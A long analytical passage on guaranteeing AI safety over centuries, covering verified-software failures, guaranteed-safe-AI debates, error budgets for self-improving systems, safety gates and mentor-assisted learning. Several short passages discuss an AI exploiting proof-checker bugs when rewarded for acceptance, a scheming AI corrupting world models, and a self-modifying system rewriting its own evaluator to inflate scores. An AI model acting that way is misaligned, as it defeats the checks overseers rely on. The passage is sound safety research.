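Yet the proof has made the problem easier, because engineers can measure as many gusts as they like while the drone is safely on the ground, and can use the fan's design to calculate its greatest push. In a guarantee against AI catastrophe, the air currents correspond to everything that people, other AI systems and nature might do for 300 years, and nobody knows of a limit on that.

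### How verified software fails

Engineers have used proofs on real software long enough to see what goes wrong. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation is faithful. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool wrote random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

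"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, which is partly proved correct, sometimes produced wrong code without warning. But CompCert's bugs were in different places from those in the other compilers. Six were in a part that the proof didn't cover. Two more came from the formal description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert's developers had relied on the assembler, the program that processes the compiler's output, to reject numbers that were too large, and it did reject them.

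Of the 79 bugs reported in the widely used compiler GCC, 49 were in the middle stage, which rearranges programs to make them faster, while CompCert had none in that stage. By early 2011, CompCert's developers had extended the proof to some of the faulty code. After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues could no longer find any program that the newest version translated wrongly.

A later study found a similar pattern in a different kind of software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers in agreement. They found 16 bugs:

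| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. Mature systems without proofs had many such bugs, which suggests that the proofs helped prevent them.

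One of the 11 bugs resembles the fan example. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose messages or deliver them twice. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old. The theorem about the algorithm was true, but the real network never met its assumptions. Two of the bugs in the verification tools were more worrying because they could make the tools approve an incorrect program.

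Fonseca and colleagues warn that they studied only three systems, all research prototypes, but the problem isn't limited to prototypes. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in software based on a formally specified protocol, and attributes them to the gap between the specification and the code programmers write from it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though it also credits formal specifications with preventing far more bugs than remain.

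Proof checkers can be wrong too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reports that developers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the program that checks CompCert's proof. One of these bugs made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Monniaux and Boulmé don't think this threatens CompCert, because its developers are unlikely to exploit such a bug on purpose, or to trigger one by accident in a way that gets past both inspection and testing.

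Altogether, this is good evidence that proof works on whatever it covers. Most of the failures occurred where a verified program interacts with hardware, networks and users, which are also the things that would change most over 300 years. Even if the program stayed the same for the whole period, someone would have to check those interactions again after every change around it.

### Andrew Dickson's objections

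The boundary between a program such as CompCert and the rest of the world is fairly small. The sharpest dispute about guaranteed safe AI is whether anyone could describe that boundary for an advanced AI. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world is not such a system. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour "over short periods of time".

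Dickson's main example is the lander that set the Perseverance rover down on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

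Dickson also thinks the programme promises too much, namely a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñe correctly replied that this is a misreading, since the specification can allow for some probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition explicitly includes limits on probabilities. But the reply doesn't answer the main objection, because the probability is still calculated inside the model.

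Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers that objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can leave out most of the world and still support a sound guarantee if it errs on the side of caution. To prove that a machine won't overheat, engineers need to know only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, not its exact value. The 40 cm limit in the tunnel works the same way, since the proof doesn't require a forecast of each gust.

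The disagreement is clearest about viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could check whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes the much narrower question of whether any protein made by the virus could help it get through the membrane of a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. Because the test is so cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

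This is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee needs a complete simulation, but it is less convincing as a plan. Ammann agrees that the full system is beyond present capabilities. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A cautious test also protects only against the harms it covers. Dickson points out that a test for viruses that can enter cells by themselves would miss a dangerous sequence that someone inserted directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

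Steve Omohundro, who helped develop the idea of provably safe AI, gives a different reply in the discussion of Dickson's post. He argues that engineers can design each system so that its safety is easy to prove. They therefore don't need a method that can verify every possible program, which critics often say is impossible. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Omohundro's reply also weakens this argument, because a designer can choose the easy cases.

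Designing a system for proof works best when the property concerns the system itself. A commenter in the same discussion accepts that a program could come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a description of every server it might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. A guarantee against catastrophe is like the database example, because it concerns what the AI does to everything else.

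People are even harder to describe than servers. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology when the programme is meant for AI systems able to exploit that psychology. Ammann doesn't claim to have such a model, and writes that the approach is unsuited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what individual people do, and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains. The proposal is to contain the AI and use only outputs that have passed verification. That could make many useful systems safer, but someone would still have to ensure that nobody runs a similar AI without the containment.

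Ammann also restricts the programme to AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This is sensible, since such a discovery could invalidate any model based on known physics. But a 300-year guarantee would have to cover more capable systems too, or show that nobody will build them.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer all such objections by arguing that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They add that an AI can carry out complicated plans against humanity only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, in which case an accurate world model must be possible. Making the assumptions explicit is a real advantage over testing. The second argument shows that a good model could exist, but perhaps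 only inside an AI that people have no reason to trust yet.

### When proofs become cheap

For a long time, the main obstacle was labour, because verifying even simple properties of software took highly specialised people a great deal of work. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD by 2026. Ammann noted that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. The experts' expectations were, if anything, too modest, since by late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and written proofs that a computer could check.

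When proofs take little work to produce, developers can extend verification to the connecting code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in their study. They can also prove a property again after each update, which matters if the leading AI system changes every few months. And they can replace old software in power grids and water systems with verified versions, which would remove some of the ways an AI or its users could do great damage. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both favour verifying this kind of software, though Hatfield-Dodds says it doesn't replace work on the safety of AI itself.

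People don't need to trust the AI that writes a proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. But bugs in the checker are more serious when an AI writes the proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé could dismiss such bugs because CompCert's developers were honest and unlikely to hit one by accident. An AI that tries billions of possible proofs, and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one, is much more likely to find a bug, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Using several independent checkers would reduce this risk, as long as they don't share the same mistake.

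It is less clear whether AI will also make models and specifications easier to produce. Dickson doubts it will do so before AI is dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find cases its designers overlooked, but doesn't want them to do all the modelling, because a mistaken or scheming AI could corrupt the guarantee. Human experts would still have to review the result, and to continue doing so for as long as the world keeps changing. As proving gets faster, that review will take up a larger share of the total effort.

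In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It shows that a proof can extend beyond the training data, which no test can do. The specification was easy because everyone agrees on what correct addition is, but there is no comparable definition of a harmless action.

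Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, draws a related distinction between finding acceptable answers faster and changing which answers are acceptable. In an experiment, a program repaired small pieces of faulty code by submitting proposed changes to a checker. On the largest version of the task, it needed an average of 1,094 proposals when it guessed blindly and about 10 when it used the checker's feedback to rule out bad guesses. Both methods could solve the same 2,187 problems, because the checker's rules for accepting changes stayed the same. By the same reasoning, finding proofs a hundred times faster doesn't bring a specification any closer to what people mean by safety.

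Repeating a check has a similar limit, because it reduces only random errors. Lu considers a checker that randomly gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. The majority verdict of $N$ independent runs is then wrong with probability at most $e^{-N/18}$, so about 460 runs would bring the error below the one in 100 billion that a billion rewrites require. Random errors are therefore not a major obstacle to Yudkowsky's long chain. But if a systematic error makes the checker accept something false, all 460 runs will accept it. Lu's results assume that whatever the checker accepts is correct, and Lu says that this assumption needs separate justification, particularly when the checker is itself a trained AI.

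Lu also treats the choice of a successor as a separate problem. Proving which tasks a new version can complete does not show that its good test results will carry over to actual use. To show that, Lu's method needs fresh evaluations and a justified allowance for the difference between test and real conditions. The experiment used only small logical programs, and Lu establishes no such result for AI agents already in use.

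## Keeping total error bounded over endless modifications

When nobody can prove that a new version of an AI system is safe, developers must decide from tests whether to adopt it, and any such decision can be wrong. As with yearly risks, a fixed limit on the total probability of error can still cover an endless series of decisions if the probability allowed for each one shrinks fast enough for the sum to be finite.

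One simple schedule gives the $k$-th change an allowance of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

where $\delta$ is the error budget, the total probability of error for the whole series. Each fraction $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$ equals $\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, so the first $K$ allowances add up to $\delta\left(1-\frac{1}{K+1}\right)$, which never exceeds $\delta$. With a budget of 1%, the first change gets 0.5%, the second 0.17%, and the millionth about $10^{-14}$. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so the total stays within 1% even if each decision depends on earlier results.

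Statisticians call this alpha-spending. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes it as a pool of wealth that can never fall below zero. Every test reduces the pool by its allowance, whatever the result.

If developers know how many decisions they will make, they can split the budget equally. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) describes this rule, which gives each of $N$ tests $\delta/N$. For a million changes and a budget of 1%, each change gets $10^{-8}$. That is less than the shrinking schedule gives to roughly the first thousand changes and more than it gives to the rest. However, no budget remains for changes after the millionth.

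Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors an AI during use and divides a total error probability $\delta$ equally across three risks and $T$ steps. It estimates the risks from the AI's data, hardware and model separately, and each has an agreed limit. Each risk may exceed its limit with a probability of at most $\delta/(3T)$ per step, so all three stay within their limits throughout with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

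For a budget of 1% and 300 yearly steps, the allowance is one in 90,000 per component per year. Any underestimate in the system's probabilities has to fit within that allowance. Confirming such accuracy from experience alone would take about 270,000 yearly observations by the rule of three. Banerjee and Raju also prove a result without a time limit, but it bounds the long-run average size of violations, which is little help if the first violation is a catastrophe.

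### Statistical Gödel Machines

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025, revised 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget.

The system proposes changes and may try them out using few resources. It then picks one candidate and freezes it along with the current version, the scoring rule and the test. Before seeing any test data, it numbers the attempt and sets aside the error allowance assigned to that number. Both versions then do the same newly drawn tasks, and the test records the difference between their scores, $X_i$, which lies between −1 and 1.

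The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the current total on the new version at every task. After $n$ tasks, the gambler has

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i)$$

The system adopts the new version only if the gambler's total reaches $1/\alpha_k$. If the new version is no better on average, none of these bets favours the gambler, so by Ville's inequality the total has a probability of at most $\alpha_k$ of ever getting that high. With a budget of 1%, the total has to reach $200 on the first attempt, $11,000 on the tenth and about $100 trillion on the millionth. A rejected attempt still uses up its share $\alpha_k$ of the budget.

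The theorem follows by adding up the allowances. The probability of ever adopting a change that fails to improve the expected score is at most $\delta$, however many changes the system tries. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected score never falls. A system that rejects every change also satisfies the theorem, so the number of improvements it accepts matters too.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with looser rules in simulations, using a budget of 5%. In one, a program calculated the areas under 36 curves and could change how finely it sliced them. Its score was the share of areas it got right to within 0.001. Each rule went through 2,000 simulated histories of 40 proposed changes:

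| Rule for adopting a change | Histories with a bad change | Average final score | Comparisons per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Passes a test at the 5% level, no total budget | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Passes a test within a total budget of 5% | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Careful testing was much safer than a quick look, but the total error budget added work without improving safety. When the areas had to be accurate to within 0.0001, even the quick look led to no bad changes.

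In another set of simulations, the proposed changes were helpful, useless or harmful at random. A total error budget reduced the share of histories in which the system adopted a useless or harmful change from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all of the difference came from useless changes, and even without the budget, at most one history in 2,000 contained a harmful change. The budget also blocked improvements. When the largest available improvements were small, the system adopted an average of 0.32 improvements per history with the budget and 1.3 without it.

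Forty proposals are too few to show the main advantage of a budget. A rule that actually adopted 5% of useless changes would have a 99.4% chance of adopting at least one out of 100, whereas the budget keeps that chance below 5% even for a million. The only test of the current procedure on a real learning system covered just two proposed changes. An image classifier adopted the first, which raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and rejected the second.

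### The judge has to stay outside the system

Every version must be scored on the same metric, since a change that improves on last year's objective may do worse on this year's. A version must also pass only if it is a real improvement. If the test accepted any version at most 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, 100 changes could lower the score by 10 points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software in which this gradual decline is called "bio-creep".

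The evidence must have played no part in choosing the candidate, and it must come from the conditions that the guarantee covers. In the image experiment, the test used pictures drawn at random from a fixed pool of about 50,000, so the result holds for that pool and not for photographs in general. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a similar theorem for AI agents that rewrite their own harness (the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model). If the users' tasks change over time, the guaranteed improvement shrinks by the accumulated change, so enough change cancels the guarantee.

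The system must also be unable to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. Otherwise it could raise its score by rewriting the evaluator. Developers already build some systems this way. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent edit its harness but keeps every safeguard, including a scan for cheating during evaluations, in parts the agent can't modify.

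A protected evaluator suits a short project better than a 300-year one, because people would have to replace it repeatedly as tasks and computers changed. Wu and colleagues say that each replacement needs its own justification, which their theorem doesn't supply. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) likewise concludes that lasting revisions need continual validation, because both the tasks and the evaluator drift.

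Some agents already produce the data they learn from and the tests that judge them. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies the same kind of error budget to such agents and leaves open whether the guarantee still holds. Sengupta points out that a theorem's conclusion can still be true when its assumptions fail, so the system may still be improving even though nobody has a certificate for it.

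Even if every condition holds, the theorem concerns the average score. Suppose a change raises the average from 0.70 to 0.75 but brings a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per task. If a catastrophe scores zero, that chance lowers the average by less than a millionth. A good test will accept the change, and this isn't an error under the theorem, although the chance of at least one catastrophe over a million tasks would be 63%. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses.

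### Why later approvals cost more

The shrinking allowances look impossible to meet, since nobody can run $10^{14}$ tests before the millionth change. For average performance, nobody has to. Suppose a new version is better by $\mu$ on average, and developers want a probability of at least $1-\beta$ of approving it. For a simple test with a fixed sample, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to make

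$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

comparisons. The allowance enters only through its logarithm, so the sample grows slowly. The third column below gives the sample for a 90% chance of approving an improvement of 10 percentage points:

| Change | Allowance, budget 1% | Comparisons to approve a 10-point improvement | Clean trials to show that catastrophe is no likelier than the allowance |
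|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% | 2,900 | 600 |
| 10th | 0.009% | 4,200 | 33,000 |
| 1,000th | $10^{-8}$ | 6,800 | 300 million |
| 1,000,000th | $10^{-14}$ | 10,400 | 300 trillion |

In the last column, the budget limits catastrophes themselves instead of mistaken approvals, so each new version's probability of causing a catastrophe must be no higher than its allowance. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three divided by the allowance in trials without a catastrophe, and each trial has to simulate the version's whole period of use. Even these numbers are too low, because a 5% chance of error at every change would itself exceed the budget.

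Scoring a catastrophe as extremely bad would greatly increase the sample the test needs. The test requires scores within fixed limits, so if a catastrophe is scored as a million times worse than an ordinary failure, every ordinary difference in score shrinks by a factor of a million. By the formula above, the required sample then grows by a factor of a trillion.

If developers can't collect more evidence for each later change, approvals become increasingly rare. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) notes that under alpha-spending, the chance of detecting a real effect tends to zero over time. Wu and colleagues calculated this drop for a 10-point improvement and at most 512 observations. Their test had a 28.7% chance of approving the improvement at a constant 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance on the tenth attempt under a total error budget of 5%. No test could have exceeded 14.6% on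 that attempt with the same data.

They also prove that approvals can eventually stop. Suppose that any set of results is at most $C$ times as likely under a good change as under a useless one. A test that approves useless changes with probability at most $\alpha_k$ then approves good ones with probability at most $C\alpha_k$. Summed over an unlimited future, the expected number of approvals is at most $C\delta$. With ten yes-or-no observations per change, $C$ is at most $2^{10}$, so a budget of $\delta = 1\%$ allows at most about ten approvals on average, ever. With 512 observations, the expected number is still finite, but the bound has more than 150 digits and is too large to help predict when approvals will stop.

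Collecting more evidence for each change avoids this limit, and the table shows that little extra evidence is needed as long as the improvements stay the same size. Improvements on a fixed score can't stay the same size indefinitely, because a score that runs from 0 to 100% has room for only ten improvements of 10 points. Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the sample needed to confirm it. Cai and colleagues similarly find that confirming ever smaller gains near the top of the scale can take more and more evaluation.

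Starting a new budget would make approvals easier again, but the limit on total error over the system's lifetime would no longer hold. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) compares plain alpha-spending with newer rules designed to detect more real effects for the same total error. Many statisticians instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of approvals that are wrong, which works well when a later check can catch the mistakes. For AI changes, a rate of 1% would allow about 10,000 mistakes in a million approvals, any of which might be irreversible.

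### Finite risk against unlimited improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a system can keep improving forever with finite total risk. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that it accepts the $n$-th change if that change is unsafe, and $\text{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the $\delta_n$ to be finite and the sum of the $\text{TPR}_n$ to be infinite. A gate can meet the first requirement alone by rejecting every change, or the second alone by accepting every change.

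The two requirements conflict if the gate is a classifier that judges changes by features that safe and unsafe ones share. Whatever range of features it accepts to let safe changes through, some unsafe changes also fall within it. A standard inequality makes this precise:

$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much the two groups overlap. If $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, and the overlap is of an ordinary kind, the right-hand sides have a finite sum, so the expected number of accepted improvements is finite too.

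Suppose the classifier gives each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. The inequality then holds with $C \approx 2.7$ and $\beta = 2/3$. Under the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ with a budget of 1%, the right-hand sides add up to less than 0.5, so even if every proposal in an endless series were safe, the classifier would accept fewer than one of them on average.

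Scrivens's own example covers a million changes with the same bell curves. The classifier does best by splitting its budget equally across them, and with a total budget of 1 it accepts at most about 87 safe changes. A verifier accepts about 500,000 if it recognises half the safe changes and never accepts an unsafe one. A budget of 1 is very generous, because it allows one unsafe acceptance on average if all the proposals are unsafe. With a budget of 1%, the classifier's maximum falls to about 2.

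The ceiling is low because the classifier has little evidence about each change. If the bell curves were 5.6 standard deviations apart, it could accept half the safe changes even with a budget of 1%. Averaging about 32 independent measurements of each change would separate the curves that far. Averaging would help detect a flaw that shows up in ordinary measurements, but not one that almost never does.

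The proof also leaves an exception, because the best classifier may accept infinitely many improvements if the allowances shrink only just fast enough to have a finite sum, as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$ does. The ceiling for a fixed number of changes still applies and rises slowly, from about 33 for 10,000 changes to 87 for a million.

The main results assume a stationary process, in which safe and unsafe proposals each come from a fixed distribution. An appendix extends them to changing distributions, as long as the two groups never become too easy to tell apart. The appendix applies the extension to every schedule with a finite sum, which contradicts the exception in the main text. Its proof gives only a bound that grows with the number of changes, so it doesn't establish that the total is finite. Better methods of detecting unsafe changes could also raise the ceiling over time.

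### What the verifier needs to know

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version that is known to be safe with some margin $m$, such as a robot that always stays at least that far from obstacles. If moving the system's parameters by a distance $d$ changes its behaviour by at most $Ld$, then any change smaller than $m/L$ is safe, and checking it takes one measurement of distance. This check is also a yes-or-no rule, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, and there are no unsafe changes within that distance. The check has an advantage over a classifier because it uses a known value of $L$.

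Scrivens (2026) tested both kinds of gate on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*. All 18 classifiers failed, including one that had labelled its training examples perfectly. But most kept a constant threshold and therefore a roughly constant error rate, which adds up to infinity over endless modifications. These failures illustrate the problem, but they don't show how well a classifier with shrinking allowances would do.

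The verifier accepted all 500 changes it was given, and none was unsafe. These changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers, and the verifier accepted almost none of the larger size. The figure of 500,000 approvals in a million therefore assumes that the system can improve in very small steps.

To change beyond the safe region, the system can stop at the edge, check its new version thoroughly and draw a new region around it. On a simulated robot arm, this improved performance over ten regions without accepting any unsafe changes. When Scrivens added obstacles, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens had estimated $L$ from samples for these runs, and an estimate that is too low makes the region too large. Scrivens could calculate a proven limit on $L$ for networks with up to 17,408 parameters, but not for large language models.

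Scrivens also tried the method while training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The distance check approved 158 of 200 training steps, and the other 42 went to a full safety check of ten hostile prompts. The model passed every time. In a second run, which used 50 prompts instead of ten, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks, and the final version was unsafe by that standard. The distance check approved about the same share of steps in both runs because it measures only how far the model has moved from a version that passed, however weak the test was.

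## Guarantees that are renewed as the system runs

Scrivens's robot arm changed a little, stopped for a thorough check and then changed a little more. People could manage AI as a whole the same way, with a chain of short guarantees instead of a single 300-year guarantee. Each would last only until the next check, when people could renew it using everything they had learned since the last check.

Short guarantees are much easier to support. Under the flat-prior formula, 100 years without a catastrophe imply only a 25% chance of surviving the next 300 years, but a 99% chance of surviving the next year. Assessors also need to judge only the systems in use at the time, not designs that nobody has thought of yet.

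### Starting small

Companies already introduce risky products this way. A maker of driverless cars puts a few on public roads and adds more if they have no serious accidents. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how quickly a company can expand use while keeping the risk of each stage within a chosen limit. They call the process bootstrapping because some initial confidence justifies limited use, and safe use then builds the confidence to justify wider use.

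Their simplest model starts with a probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous fault, in which case its design will never cause an accident. If it does have a fault, every trip carries the same unknown risk $q$. The assessor commits to a value of $P$ but not to any beliefs about $q$, so the calculation uses whichever $q$ gives the worst result. Let $x = (1-q)^T$ be the chance that a faulty system would complete $T$ trips without an accident. After $T$ safe trips, the probability of an accident in the next $kT$ trips is at most

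$$\max_{0\le x\le 1}\ \frac{(1-P)\,x\,(1-x^k)}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

A fault that causes accidents often would probably have shown up already, and one that almost never causes them adds little risk to the next stage. The worst case is a fault between these extremes. With $P = 92\%$ and $k = 5$, that fault had about a 70% chance of causing no accident so far, and the bound on the chance of an accident in the next stage is just under 5%. So an assessor who was initially 92% sure that the system had no fault can be 95% sure, after one safe year, that the next five years of the same use will be safe.

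The initial confidence needed depends heavily on how far ahead the assessor wants to look:

| Length of the next stage, compared with the record | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no accident | Initial confidence needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One twenty-fifth | 7% | 53% |
| One fifth | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 95% | 99% |

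If the next stage is short relative to the system's operating record, the assessor can start with modest confidence and gain the rest from the record. If the next stage is 100 times as long as the record, the assessor must start with about as much confidence as they want to have at the end. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air".

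The model counts trips instead of years, so a growing fleet uses up its guarantee faster. In one example, a company runs five vehicles in a closed site such as a mine for two years without an accident. At $k = 5$, the guarantee covers another ten years with the same fleet. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the guarantee covers only the next ten months, although this period lengthens as safe operation continues. If it instead adds three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15 months. When a fleet grows by the same number every month for a long time, the guaranteed period settles at $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ times the time already operated, or about 1.45 times for $k = 5$.

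AI use has grown by a percentage each year, which is harder to keep up with. If use multiplies by $g$ every year, the total use to date does too, and the guaranteed period is

$$\frac{\ln(k+1)}{\ln g}$$

years. The length of the record has dropped out, so the period never gets longer. At the recent 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents, it stays at about 14 months for $k = 5$. At 10% a year, it stays at about 19 years. This assumes, as before, that the risk is proportional to use.

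The model is attractive for a long guarantee because the total risk can never exceed 8%, the chance that the fault was there at the start. Every stage depends on that same possible fault. If the stages were independent, four stages with a 5% risk each would have a total risk of about 19%.

That only works if the system and its surroundings stay the same. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for simple vehicles in factories and mines, but not for cars on public roads, whose developers keep upgrading them. The old record can still count if the upgrade did not make the car less safe, but new doubt about each version would add to the total again.

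A high value of $P$ is also hard to justify for a complex system. Bishop and colleagues note that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Engineers had checked both at great expense. For a system that probably has some faults, the assessor can replace "no faults" with "a failure rate below some very small bound". The calculation then works over any period in which failures at that rate would add almost nothing to the risk. For a 1% target over 300 years, the bound would have to be well below 3 in 100,000 a year, which is what the guarantee was meant to establish.

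In this model, a single accident reduces confidence that the system is free of faults to zero, because it proves that the system has one. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for the early use of a car, where one crash is a strong warning and engineers can then look for the cause. For catastrophic failures, the warning has to come from a less serious event.

### Asking a mentor

A system could also ask for help between these checks whenever it meets something unfamiliar. Most learning algorithms work by trial and error, which is unacceptable if an error can be irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor instead, as a medical AI might consult a doctor.

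At each step $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$. It either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these numbers, as it was for yearly risks. Plaut and colleagues compare it with the chance that the mentor would have had in the same situations. If $m(x)$ is what the mentor does in situation $x$, the agent's excess risk is

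$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t, m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Researchers usually require only that a learning algorithm's average loss per step approach zero, which permits any number of disasters if they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total excess risk to approach zero.

The agent can't ask the mentor about every situation, so it needs to apply old answers to new ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation raises the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the measure of distance has to treat two camera images of a junction as far apart even if they differ only in whether a small light is red or green.

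Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, if the share of steps on which an agent asks goes to zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case excess risk of catastrophe goes to 100%. Their proof uses many mistakes that are each almost harmless.

Suppose every situation is a point on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other adds a risk of catastrophe of at most one in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no clue about the others. The mentor always knows the safe action, so it is certain to avoid catastrophe. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It will choose wrongly about 450,000 times, with an average risk of one in 40,000 each time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$,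 or one in 77,000.

The outlook is much better if the mentor follows a rule that the agent could learn in an ordinary, harmless setting. The agent must know a family of possible rules that includes the mentor's, and the family must not be too complicated. Plaut and colleagues measure its complexity in two ways. The Littlestone dimension reflects how long an opponent who picks the situations could keep the agent making mistakes, and the result holds if this dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the family contains every possible pattern of answers. If it is finite, the result holds as long as the situations are not too concentrated on a few special cases.

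The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight and usually follows a rule chosen according to those weights. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the rules that would have answered wrongly. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering. The random questions limit how many mistakes it makes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

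Under these conditions, the total excess risk and the share of steps that need a question both approach zero as the planned run gets longer. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, then apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds shrink as

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)} \quad\text{and}\quad T^{-1/(4n+2)}$$

respectively. It may seem odd that a longer run has a lower total risk. The agent knows the length of the run in advance, and for a longer one it asks more questions in total. With $n = 1$, a run 1,000 times as long has a tenth of the excess risk, but the agent asks about 300 times as many questions. With $n = 10$, cutting the excess risk to a tenth takes a run $10^{21}$ times as long. The bounds also contain constants that nobody has calculated for a real system, so they can't yet show that a particular AI will stay within 1%.

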